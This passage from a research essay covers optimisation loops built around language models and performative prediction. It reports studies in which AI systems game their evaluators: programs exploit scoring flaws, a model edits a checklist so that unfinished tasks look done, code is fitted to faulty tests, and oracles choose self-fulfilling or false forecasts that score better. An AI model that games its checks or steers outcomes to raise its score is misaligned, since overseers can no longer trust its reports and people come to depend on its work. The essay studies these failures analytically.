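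Another commenter argued that good plans can't be separated from the agent that carries them out, because anyone executing a plan has to keep thinking along the way. Veedrac answered that the model in the story produces its actions one at a time, each based on what has happened so far, and that "optimality" referred to the quality of each action. The bit-string example partly supports the commenter. Its proposer guesses at random, yet the loop finds the target 18,000 times faster than random drawing, so much of a system's power can come from the loop even when its individual answers are poor.

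One commenter also disputed whether optimised outputs are dangerous in general, noting that a measurement of a piece of wood to atomic precision is highly optimised but is only a number on paper. Veedrac agreed, but attributed the measurement's harmlessness to the narrow range of possible answers. A program that causes such a measurement to be made comes from a much wider range, which includes harmful programs.

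Another commenter couldn't see why a text predictor would model a mind that included the predictor itself. Veedrac replied that the prompt could describe the whole arrangement, including the commands for querying the model and what they cost, and a sensible continuation would then have to take that arrangement into account. This is plausible, but it depends heavily on what the prompt's writer includes. In the story, the scripts write the prompt, and the commenter who said that the essay read "more like a story than an argument" had a fair point about those steps.

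### Proposers and evaluators

Researchers have built the simpler kind of loop many times, with a language model as the proposer and a program as the evaluator. Google DeepMind introduced two early examples in 2023. OPRO prompted the model with earlier answers and their scores to get better answers, while FunSearch evolved short programs and found new mathematical constructions. AlphaEvolve extended the method to larger algorithms and hardware code in 2025, and an open version called OpenEvolve soon followed. All four systems keep an archive of the best candidates, show some of it to the model, and score what the model returns.

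Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that such a memory often adds little, although the bit-string figures suggest it should be very valuable. They replayed 600 logged runs of OpenEvolve and two 2026 successors, EvoX and AdaEvolve, with 40 runs of 200 steps for each method on each of five tasks. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote the candidate programs. For comparison, the same model wrote 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone.

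Earlier studies usually gave evolution and independent sampling the same number of candidates. This favours evolution, which uses more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per candidate because its prompts include the program under revision and part of the archive. One evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, and one independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. The table gives evolution's best score divided by that of independent sampling, with the range across the three methods.

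| Task | Equal number of candidates | Equal number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Broadcasting data between clouds | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Packing circles in a square | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Scheduling language-model requests | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Evolution kept a large advantage only on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues attribute this to the task's long series of possible small improvements, where editing a good program keeps producing better ones. The bit string can also be improved in many small steps, and its random proposer starts with no knowledge. A language model can often write a decent scheduling program at the first attempt, so memory has less to add. The evolutionary runs were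 still improving when the comparison ended, so the true advantage could be larger.

The study also shows that these loops optimize their evaluator's score even when a program can raise it without doing the task. In transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's best program scored 5.06 times as high as the best independent sample by scheduling only 3 of the 300 transactions, an omission the evaluator did not detect. When Oved and colleagues excluded programs that left transactions out, the ratio fell to 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 top-scoring programs all used the same trick.

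Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) point out in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* that the archive makes this worse, because one program with an inflated score can become the parent of most later ones. Their system, Vesper, uses a separate agent to inspect each candidate's code and prevent programs that exploit the scoring from becoming parents.

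Other searches have had the same problem. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in its working memory. The search produced a program that did nothing, and the evaluator accepted the program because it never checked that the selection fitted the memory budget. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, one user reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. A checking agent caught many common hacks before a search began, but others emerged during the search.

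All of these hacks can arise even if the proposer has no goal of scoring highly. It is enough that the model occasionally writes a program with a bug, provided that the evaluator gives the buggy program a high score and the archive keeps it. The comparer with one wrong bit is a smaller example of the same process.

### Reward hacking inside a conversation

The evaluator can also be a language model, with a conversation as the memory. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, act as both author and judge to revise 23 college application essays written by people. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested changes, the author rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. Three human annotators per essay then scored every version with the same rubric, without seeing the conversation.

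With GPT-3.5, the judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. As the rewriting went on, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

The researchers also ran a second judge with the same model and rubric, but gave it one essay at a time and none of the conversation. Its scores stayed close to the human scores. Both judges had the same weights, so the first judge's inflated scores came from what was in its memory.

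Pan and colleagues then varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. The gap between judge and human scores appeared when author and judge saw the same number of rounds, and it grew when both saw three rounds instead of one. The gap was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers of rounds. The researchers suspect that a shared context leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. The effect was weaker in GPT-4.

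In a separate 2024 paper, Alexander Pan and colleagues studied a side effect of such loops. Jane Pan's group reports that the paper had a model repeatedly rewrite tweets to increase engagement, and that the tweets also became more toxic in tests with simulated readers. The engagement score didn't account for toxicity, whereas the essay judge misjudged the quality it was scoring.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, tested whether a model retrying a task in a loop can find tricks that it misses in single attempts. In their main task, the model receives a checklist of incomplete research tasks and can get a high reward only by editing the checklist to make them look finished. After a failed attempt, the model sees its reward, reflects on how to improve, and tries again with the attempt, reward and reflection still in its context.

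In 10,000 independent attempts, gpt-4o-mini never edited the checklist. With repeated reflection, it did so in 2% of runs. Zero cases in 10,000 make a rate above 0.03% per attempt unlikely, so even ten independent attempts would produce an edit at most about 0.3% of the time. Extra attempts alone don't explain the 2%. Other models went from just above 0% to as much as 97%, and the more capable ones needed fewer rounds. None of them altered its own reward function in these runs.

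The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether stronger models are safer in a loop. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict. A stronger model judges essays better, which makes the evaluator more accurate, but in the checklist task the evaluator always rewards cheating, and a stronger model discovers this sooner. That task also exaggerates the problem, since no honest answer could earn the reward.

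Later work has found the same effect in newer models. *COBALT* (2026) gave models programming problems with some incorrect test cases and let them revise their code after seeing the results. The models couldn't change the tests, but they often changed their code to pass the incorrect ones. Training on examples with faulty tests reduced some of this behaviour.

These hacks normally disappear when the conversation ends. Wahi (2026) explains in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a hack in a stored prompt can last much longer. In one production system, an automatic revision to the prompt led the model to use words that the judge tended to accept. The share of its explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while its precision at identifying defects stayed the same. The revised prompt would have applied to every later user, even though the model's weights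 had not changed.

### Scaffold effects and format effects

Most safety tests still examine a model without any scaffold. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, and collected 60,112 scored answers. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The first scaffold, ReAct, alternates written reasoning with actions. The second uses several agents. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, answers each part in a separate query, and combines the results.

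ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as equivalent to no effect. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. On its face, this suggests that breaking up a task makes a model less safe.

Part of the explanation is that many of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the options when it split up the questions. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 contained marked options at the start, but at most five still did when they reached any given worker. The workers wrote free-form answers, and a final query had to match these to options the workers had never seen.

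Gringras therefore tested answer format separately by giving models the same questions with and without answer options. Removing the options raised the safety score by 4.8 points on the bias benchmark and 19.6 points on sycophancy. These gaps partly reflect the scoring, since a program scored the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the free ones. A different scaffold, which gave each of three workers the whole question, made little difference to the results. With multiple choice, models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without the scaffold. When they answered freely, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it.

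So the format of a question often affected the measured score more than the scaffold did. But format can't fully explain why map-reduce scored lower overall, because free answers scored higher on the bias and sycophancy benchmarks. The loss of information between the workers and the final query probably also contributed.

The averages also combine very different results from individual models. On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Opus had helped to build the test pipeline, which is a reason to replicate the results independently.

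This study bears only indirectly on the question of goals. A benchmark item ends with one answer, so a loop has little opportunity to meet an obstacle and try something else. The results do show that ordinary code around a model can change the model's answers, sometimes just by dropping half of the question.

### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes today's agents as a predictive core joined to an engineered runtime. The core is a language model that first learned to predict text. The runtime is the scaffold, and it holds much of what we would expect a mind to contain, such as the record of past events, the available actions, the permissions, and the rules for retrying and stopping. The two exchange only text and structured commands. The title alludes to Descartes's division of mind from body, although here the division is within the control system.

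Brains have no such division. They evolved to control bodies, and their predictions developed to serve that control, so the parts that predict are tightly connected with the parts that store memories and move muscles. A language model instead gets its competence by learning from records of what people did, which are full of plans and corrections that the runtime can use.

Separating the core from the runtime lets developers log every command, restrict the tools, and stop the loop from outside. It also makes the system fragile, because the core receives only what is in the text. Small changes to the prompt's format or to how the runtime stores memories can greatly change the system's behaviour. A model may look incapable of a task until someone fixes the scaffold, and then do much better.

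Commercial agents are less clear evidence than they first seem that predictors become goal-directed in loops. A coding agent that keeps revising a program until the tests pass is certainly goal-directed as a system. But developers have usually trained its model by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of whole tasks, which lacks the protection that Demski described, so the model is no longer just a predictor. When such an agent works around an obstacle, its persistence may come from the retry rule or from what the training put into the weights.

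Several of the results above are weaker evidence for the mechanism because gpt-5-mini and all the models that edited their checklists had been trained further after learning to predict text. The comparison of the two essay judges is better evidence, because the judges had different memories but the same weights. The bit string is still the best evidence, because its proposer can't have a goal of any kind.

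*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that control will keep moving from the runtime into the model. As developers train models on long sequences of tool use, the models learn when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from errors, even if the runtime looks the same from outside. This should make agents more reliable over long tasks, but harder to redirect by changing the code around them. At the courier company, changing "highest" to "lowest" was enough to make every parcel late. If the company trained a model to choose the streets and rewarded it for punctual deliveries, that edit might no longer work.

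## Predictions that change the outcome they describe

So far the courier company has kept its forecasts private. Suppose it now posts on a public website its forecast of the chance that the bridge will be clear at nine o'clock. That chance would be 0.9 if nobody read the website, but drivers do read it, and more of them take the bridge when the forecast is higher. Let p be the posted forecast and f(p) the true chance once drivers have seen it, and suppose that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. Posting 0.9 attracts so many cars that the true chance falls to 0.18. Posting 0.18 keeps most of them away, and the true chance rises to about 0.76. The only forecast that is still correct after publication is 0.5, because 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

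Researchers call a prediction performative when publishing it changes the probability of the outcome it describes. If f(p) is that probability after the forecaster announces p, then a forecast with f(p) = p is a fixed point, meaning it is correct once announced.

### When a correct forecast exists

For an event that either happens or doesn't, a fixed point must exist if f is continuous, which means roughly that the true chance never jumps as the forecast changes. The difference f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0, because f(0) is a probability, and it can't be positive at p = 1, because f(1) is at most 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for any finite number of outcomes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions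 with proper scoring rules*, add that there is exactly one fixed point if any change in the forecast moves the true chance by at most a fixed fraction, below one, of that change. In the bridge example, that fraction is 0.8.

Social scientists made this argument in 1954. Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster could publish an accurate election forecast when some voters join the likely winner and others rally to the loser. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked the same about public forecasts in economics. All three concluded that a correct public forecast is possible even when people react to it, provided their reactions vary continuously with the forecast. The forecaster still has to know those reactions well enough to find that forecast.

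If the true chance of an event does not vary continuously with the forecast, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose every driver takes the bridge when the forecast is 0.5 or higher, which makes the true chance 0.2, and avoids it otherwise, which makes the true chance 0.8. Only 0.2 or 0.8 could then be correct, but forecasting either one makes the other the true chance.

The sociologist Robert Merton described both kinds of feedback. In 1936 he wrote about the "suicidal prophecy", a belief that leads people to act in ways that make it untrue. In 1948 he coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" and illustrated it with an invented bank run. Depositors who believe the bank is insolvent withdraw their money, others see them and do the same, and the withdrawals make the bank fail. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, recounts that Merton required the original belief to be false,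 a condition that is hard to apply when the facts were unsettled beforehand. Biggs prefers to ask whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. He also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what happened, as when the depositors think they foresaw the failure that they caused.

A prediction is self-fulfilling when it comes true because someone announced it and a different announcement could have come true instead. This requires at least two fixed points. Some fixed points are not self-fulfilling. A forecast that the sun will rise is correct after the announcement, but it would have been correct without it. The bridge forecast of 0.5 does depend on drivers' reactions, but no other announcement could have come true.

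### A false forecast with a better score

Proper scoring rules don't cover forecasts that change the outcome they describe. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, cite a 1956 paper in which McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. Most later work on scoring rules has kept that assumption, often without stating it.

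Suppose a town is raising money for a footbridge, and a forecaster announces the probability that the campaign will reach its target. Donors prefer to give to a campaign they expect to succeed, so a higher forecast makes success more likely. If the forecaster announces p, let the actual probability of success be f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The forecast is accurate only at the fixed point, p = 0.6, where 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

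The expected Brier loss is the sum of the forecast's squared error, (p − f(p))², and f(p) × (1 − f(p)), the uncertainty that remains even for a forecaster who knows the true chance. At 0.6 the error is zero and the uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4, for a loss of 0.24. If the forecaster announces that success is certain, the true chance rises to 0.8. The squared error is then 0.2², or 0.04, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The total loss is 0.20, so the false forecast scores better, because the campaign has become easier to predict.

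With these numbers the expression simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p, so the loss falls as the forecast p rises and is lowest at p = 1. A forecaster who wanted only a good score would exaggerate as much as possible by forecasting 1.

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld, 2022) explains the incentive by comparing the forecaster to a trader. Suppose a trader has bought many contracts that each pay $1 if the campaign succeeds, at every price up to 60 cents. The next contract costs slightly more than it is worth. But if buying it makes success more likely, it also raises the value of all the contracts the trader already owns, so the trader can still gain overall. Maximising the score from a proper scoring rule is equivalent to trading in such a market.

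A forecaster of this kind is goal-directed by the behavioural test, because its announcements depend on their effects. If fewer donors read the forecasts, so that f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p, the fixed point is still 0.6, but the best-scoring announcement becomes 0.675, which raises the true chance to about 0.62. If nobody read them, the best-scoring announcement would be the true chance. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that such an oracle essentially acts like an agent, since it tries to shape the world to improve its score.

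This conclusion assumes that the forecaster has at least a rough model of f and chooses its announcement by the expected score after people have reacted. A weather model that fits curves to old records does neither. Whether training produces a forecaster that does both depends on the method, and some methods lead to a fixed point instead.

### An honest forecast of failure

Another problem is that more than one forecast can be accurate if published. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.1. If the forecast is 0.5 or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.95. Let f give the probability of failure for each published forecast. It has two fixed points, 0.1 and 0.95, even though it jumps at 0.5. Continuity guarantees a fixed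 point but isn't necessary for one.

The newspaper would be right whether it printed a 0.1 or a 0.95 probability that the bank will fail, because the forecast changes how likely a run is. The expected Brier loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 if it prints 0.1, and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 if it prints 0.95. A forecaster that minimised its expected loss would therefore print 0.95 and cause the run. Its record would still look accurate, since banks with a forecast of 0.95 would fail 95% of the time.

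The score favors whichever forecast leads to the more predictable outcome, whether or not the bank fails. If the bank survived runs more often, so that it failed with probability 0.85 after an alarming forecast, the loss for that forecast would be 0.1275 and the calm forecast would have the lower loss. In Yudkowsky's example of the patient who reads a forecast of death and despairs, the forecast is also accurate and the outcome very predictable.

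Oesterheld and colleagues describe a smoother version of the bank run, in which the chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the Brier loss, 0.1 and 0.9 tie at 0.09, while 0.6 has a loss of 0.24. But the forecaster can get a lower loss by predicting a run with certainty, which makes the true chance 94.6% and the loss 0.054. This example therefore has both problems, because the best-scoring forecast makes a run more likely and is also inaccurate.

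### How far the best-scoring forecast can stray

Treutlein and colleagues show why all strictly proper scoring rules create these incentives. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for announcing p when the true chance is q, with higher scores better, and let G(q) = S(q, q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster. By a known theorem, a rule is strictly proper exactly when G is a curve that bends upward everywhere and S(p, q) is the height, at q, of a straight line that touches the curve at p. Such a line lies below the curve everywhere else, so honesty scores best as long as the forecast does not change q.

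The upward bend of G also determines which fixed points score best. For the Brier score, taken as minus the loss, G(q) is −q(1 − q), which is lowest at one half and rises toward both ends. For any strictly proper rule, G has at most one lowest point, and the honest score improves as q moves away from it. So for any fixed point between 0 and 1, either all the fixed points above it score better or all those below it do. If the rule treats the two outcomes alike, a fixed point farther from one half always scores better than a closer one.

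A scoring rule can favor one of the two forecasts. Suppose the newspaper pays its forecaster by the Brier score plus a bonus of one point whenever the bank survives. This rule is still strictly proper, because if forecasts had no influence, the report would not affect whether the forecaster got the bonus. But when depositors react to the forecast, the calm forecast has an expected score of 0.81 and the alarming one about 0.003. A designer could therefore steer the choice between the two, but only by building a preference for an outcome into the score, which gives the forecaster a reason to be too reassuring.

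The proof that false forecasts can score best starts with an imaginary event whose true chance always equals the announced probability, so f(p) = p. By the argument about curves, some announcement then scores better than 0.6, and under the Brier score, 1 is one such announcement. If the influence is slightly weaker, the true chance is slightly closer to 0.6 than any announcement other than 0.6, which becomes the only fixed point. The scores change only slightly, so announcing 1 still beats announcing 0.6, although it is now false. The footbridge campaign has the same form, with the true chance halfway between the announcement and 0.6.

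This means that consulting oracles only where there is a single, harmless fixed point does not guarantee safety. The campaign has a single fixed point, at 0.6, but an oracle that maximised its Brier score would output a different probability.

Calculus shows when honesty is optimal. If the best-scoring forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, and f and G are smooth, then

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p) / g′(p)

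where f′ is the slope of f, g is the slope of G and g′ is the slope of g. For the Brier score the last fraction is simply p − 0.5. The forecast is wrong by the strength of its influence times its distance from one half. When f(p) was 0.42 + 0.3p, the best announcement was 0.675 and the error was 0.3 × 0.175, or about 0.05.

The error disappears only if a slight change in the forecast would have no effect or if the forecast is exactly at the lowest point of G. The newspaper's forecast of 0.95 meets the first condition, because depositors react the same way to 0.94 and 0.96. Treutlein and colleagues prove that if a smooth f is drawn at random from a broad class, there is zero probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. This result counts even an error of one part in a million as a failure, so it does not imply that the errors are large.

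Limits on the size of the error are more informative. The next table gives them for the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome, and developers use it to train language models to predict text. "Influence" is the largest slope of f.

| Influence | Largest error, Brier | Largest error, logarithmic | Largest distance from the fixed point, Brier | Largest distance from the fixed point, logarithmic |
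|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The logarithmic score does better partly because its penalty for false certainty has no upper limit. In the footbridge campaign, the best forecast under this score is about 0.82 instead of 1, and the true chance is then 0.71. The gap of 0.11 equals the maximum given in the table. Simulations with linear versions of f confirmed that errors under both rules can reach these limits when the influence is 0.5 or less. With stronger influence, the largest errors shrink again because almost any forecast comes close to making itself true.

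Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes. They generated 1,000 random reaction functions and found the forecast with the best Brier score for 948 of them, stopping the search on the rest after two minutes. On average, the forecast was 0.10 away from the true probabilities, roughly the result of moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another, and 0.15 away from the fixed point. These are toy models with linear reactions, and nobody knows how strongly people would react to a real oracle. The results therefore show only that errors of this size can arise without unusual assumptions.

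For a yes-or-no event, some scoring rules can make the error arbitrarily small by curving G so sharply that even a small inaccuracy lowers the expected score more than the influence can raise it. The rule with g(p) = e^(Kp), for example, limits the error to the influence divided by K. To keep the error below 0.01 when the influence is 0.5, K has to be 50. But the penalty for a small mistake near 0.67 is then about 4,000 times the penalty for the same mistake near 0.5, and the ratio between 0.9 and 0.1 exceeds 10¹⁷. A human expert would get cents for some questions and millions for others, and an AI trained on such a score might become much less accurate where the penalties are small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this problem of uneven penalties. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, however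 extreme its scores. Even with two outcomes, the exponential rule makes the forecaster prefer some fixed points to others.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already reached the negative conclusion in a more specific model of yes-or-no forecasts. Chan's model also included audits, and a simple class of scoring rules avoided the problem in that model.

The forecaster could instead give a separate probability for each way people might react. The newspaper could print a 0.95 chance that the bank fails if there is a run and a 0.1 chance that it fails if there isn't. These probabilities don't depend on what the newspaper prints, so a correct answer always exists. Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail even with these conditional forecasts. The bank example suggests one reason. Only one of the two forecasts is scored, and a forecaster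 that can influence which one can expect a better score if there is a run, because the outcome is then more predictable. The same paper also describes ways around the problem, which belong with other designs for limiting feedback.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski turned these questions into a story in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). A start-up is building a machine to predict everything from the weather to politics, and the staff have conflicting theories about what it will do once everyone uses it.

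An intern argues that the machine can't be a passive observer, because people will trade shares and vote based on its forecasts. If several forecasts would each come true, the machine must have some way of choosing one, and its choice also determines which future occurs. The intern therefore wants it to learn human values. The bank example supports the intern's starting point, because accuracy alone can't decide between two accurate forecasts. It also shows that choosing by score isn't neutral. But the intern assumes that the machine will compare forecasts by what would follow from each. Demski has since noted that most learning algorithms don't look for fixed points. They might settle on one or keep cycling, like a fashion that loses its appeal once everyone has adopted it.

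An engineer doubts that the machine can calculate what a prediction would cause, because it represents its answer to a question and the observation it expects as the same thing. The probability of an event given that the machine predicts it then becomes the probability of the event given the event, which is always 1. Such a machine would treat every answer as self-confirming. But the footbridge campaign actually succeeds only 80% of the time after a forecast of certain success. The engineer's argument therefore describes how a machine could ignore f, but doesn't give a reason to expect its predictions to come true.

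The engineer later suggests that the machine might even end up maximising prediction error, through some kind of mathematical duality. Demski called this a speculative conjecture and said he imagined the engineer was trying to impress the boss.

One objection, similar to Demski's in *Partial Agency*, is that training only moves a predictor toward the answer it should have given and doesn't reward it for making events easier to predict. This is a strong objection to the idea that a forecaster will exaggerate to improve its score, but it is weaker against self-fulfilling predictions. Once a newspaper's forecaster has settled on a probability of 0.95, and publishing that forecast makes the event happen about 95% of the time, comparing its forecasts with the outcomes gives no reason to change them.

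An economist compares a predictor to a prediction market, where traders make money by being right when others are wrong. Suppose the market pays traders according to how much they improve its logarithmic score. If an event happens, a trader who moved its probability from 0.9 to 0.99 gains about 0.1, while a trader who moved it from 0.01 to 0.99 gains about 4.6. The largest profits come from events nobody else expected, so a trader who can cause events has a reason to cause surprising ones. Traders on the betting site PredictIt have created fake polls to fool other forecasters.

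This incentive is the opposite of the one in the bank example, but both can exist together. A forecaster judged alone, as in the bank example, gains by making the world more predictable, while one judged against rivals does best when its rivals are surprised. The economist's argument applies to the Predict-O-Matic only if the machine contains parts that compete for influence and can each affect events. A market has traders like that, but it is much less clear that a neural network has such parts. Demski admitted that this part of the story was rather loose.

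He was also very uncertain about the whole question, and wrote it as a story partly so that the characters could state views confidently, without caveats. He said the ending partly meant that none of them was right.

### A predictor that does not model itself

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that the Predict-O-Matic probably wouldn't search for self-fulfilling predictions, because machine-learning systems have no special awareness of themselves. If the training data mention the Predict-O-Matic, the machine models it as it would any other object in the world, such as a bridge or a bank. Maxwell called such a system a dualist, by analogy with the philosophical view that mind and body are separate.

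To choose a prediction that stays true after publication, the machine would need that prediction as an input, but it is still computing it. Maxwell contrasted this with a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the column would lower the price, and looks for a different one that would still be true after investors had read it. A program that only turns inputs into predictions wouldn't perform this extra check unless someone added it.

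One commenter replied that training favours simple networks. If a predictor had to model itself, training might well produce a network that uses the same description of its workings both to make predictions and to represent itself in its picture of the world, instead of keeping two. Maxwell answered that the training data usually contain nothing about the network, so there is little reason for it to have a model of itself. They didn't settle the question, and the answer seems to depend on how much the system's data reveal about the system.

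Maxwell offered a prize for a clear account of how a dualist predictor could go wrong, and gave it to a commenter called Bunthut. In Bunthut's example, the predictor has come to believe that "the metal box on the desk", which is the predictor itself, always makes self-fulfilling predictions that lead to as many paperclips as possible. The user asks how likely their digital records are to last a century. That depends on how well the user protects them, which depends on the box's answer. A low figure would discourage the user from protecting the records, so they would keep paper copies and need paperclips. The predictor therefore expects the box to give the lowest figure that would come true if given, and it gives that figure because it will be correct.

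Nothing in this system wants paperclips. The belief about the box is correct only because the predictor holds it, and its answers would keep confirming the belief. But Bunthut doesn't explain how a predictor would come to hold such a specific belief, so the example shows that this could happen without showing that it is likely.

In a follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell gave other ways for a predictor without a self-model to reach a fixed point. The simplest is repeated use. Suppose the courier company's forecaster is given the forecast currently on the website and estimates the chance that the bridge will be clear, given how drivers are reacting to that forecast. The company posts this estimate and runs the forecaster again. Starting from 0.9, the estimates are 0.18, 0.76, 0.30 and 0.66, each a fifth closer to 0.5 than the one before. After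 20 updates, the forecast is within 0.005 of the fixed point. The forecaster only makes one estimate at a time. The search for a fixed point comes from the company repeatedly posting the estimate and requesting a new one, which the staff stop doing once the estimate stops changing.

The loop doesn't always end at a fixed point. If f(p) were 1 − p, the answers would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. In the smooth version of the bank run, the forecast falls step by step toward 0.1 if it starts just below 0.6 and climbs toward 0.9 if it starts just above. A small error in the newspaper's first forecast could therefore determine whether there is a run, even though no part of the system compares the two outcomes.

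Two predictors that see each other's forecasts can produce the same kind of loop, though neither models itself. A predictor can also produce this loop by simulating a simpler copy of itself, which simulates a still simpler one, until the last copy crashes. Each layer then predicts the world given the answer from the layer below, which moves the prediction one step toward a fixed point.

Maxwell also considered a predictor that writes a story about the future and revises it until it is plausible. If the story includes another forecaster with a perfect record, the predictor will keep adjusting the forecaster's predictions and the events to match each other. When a reader asked for more detail, Maxwell conceded that this process might not always reach a fixed point, because correcting one mismatch can create another.

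Demski gave a more everyday case in a comment on the earlier post. Someone often asks the Predict-O-Matic what they are going to do, and tends to do what it predicts whenever they can see how. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its next predictions work better as suggestions. The person settles into habits they didn't choose, without trying to be predictable and without the machine trying to influence them. If the machine learns to anticipate this process, it does part of the search for those habits internally.

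### Measured effects and accurate forecasts that harm patients

It is hard to tell from records alone how often predictions cause what they predict. When a teacher expects a pupil to do well and the pupil does, the teacher might have recognised talent or created it by giving the pupil more attention. Biggs explains that the surest test is to change the belief and leave everything else alone. Researchers have told teachers that certain pupils, actually chosen at random, had exceptional potential, then compared those pupils' results with their classmates' at the end of the year. In medicine, researchers compare patients who believe that an inert injection is a painkiller with patients who get nothing. They can also give a real painkiller through a drip without telling the patient, which removes the effect of expecting relief.

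These experiments show that beliefs can change outcomes, but they may understate the effect because subjects often suspect a trick. In one caffeine study, a third of the people who were correctly told they had received no caffeine believed they had received some. Biggs therefore treats the experimental results as a lower limit on the effect. Bank runs are harder to study because nobody can start them at random. Economic historians instead test whether a bank's finances and outside shocks would have predicted its failure. Self-fulfilling panic is one explanation for the failures that these factors don't predict.

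In medicine, a forecast about a patient may decide the patient's treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes the danger that a model can harm patients by influencing their treatment and still predict their outcomes accurately.

A hospital has two equal-sized groups of patients with the same disease. All the patients in group A get an intensive treatment, and 80% survive the year. In group B, 60% survive with the treatment and 10% without it. Doctors have been treating half of group B, so 35% of the group survives. The hospital trains a model on these records, and the model correctly predicts survival rates of 80% for group A and 35% for group B. The hospital then reserves the treatment for patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 50%. Group B loses the treatment, and its survival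 rate falls to 10%.

Hospitals often judge such models by how well they rank patients. One common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Under the new policy, this rises from 0.73 to 0.85 because more of the patients with low forecasts die. The expected Brier loss for group B also improves, from 0.23 to 0.15. The model has become more accurate by both measures, but the new policy leads to 25 more deaths per 100 patients in group B.

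A check that compared forecasts with survival rates would show that something had changed, since the model predicted that 35% of group B would survive and only 10% did. If the hospital then refitted the model, it would learn to predict 0.10 and would pass that check too. That forecast is a fixed point, and so is 0.60, because the hospital would then treat everyone in group B and 60% would survive. But the expected Brier loss is 0.09 at 0.10 and 0.24 at 0.60, so a hospital that picked the forecast with the better score would pick 0.10 and leave the patients untreated.

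## Retraining on outcomes the predictor helped to cause

When a hospital refits its survival model, the new data include patients whose treatment the old model influenced. Many developers similarly deploy a predictor, let people act on its predictions, and fit the next version to the outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges more interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default. The higher rate makes default more likely, and the bank trains its next model on data that include the extra defaults. Developers usually treat such changes in the data as a nuisance and respond by retraining more often.

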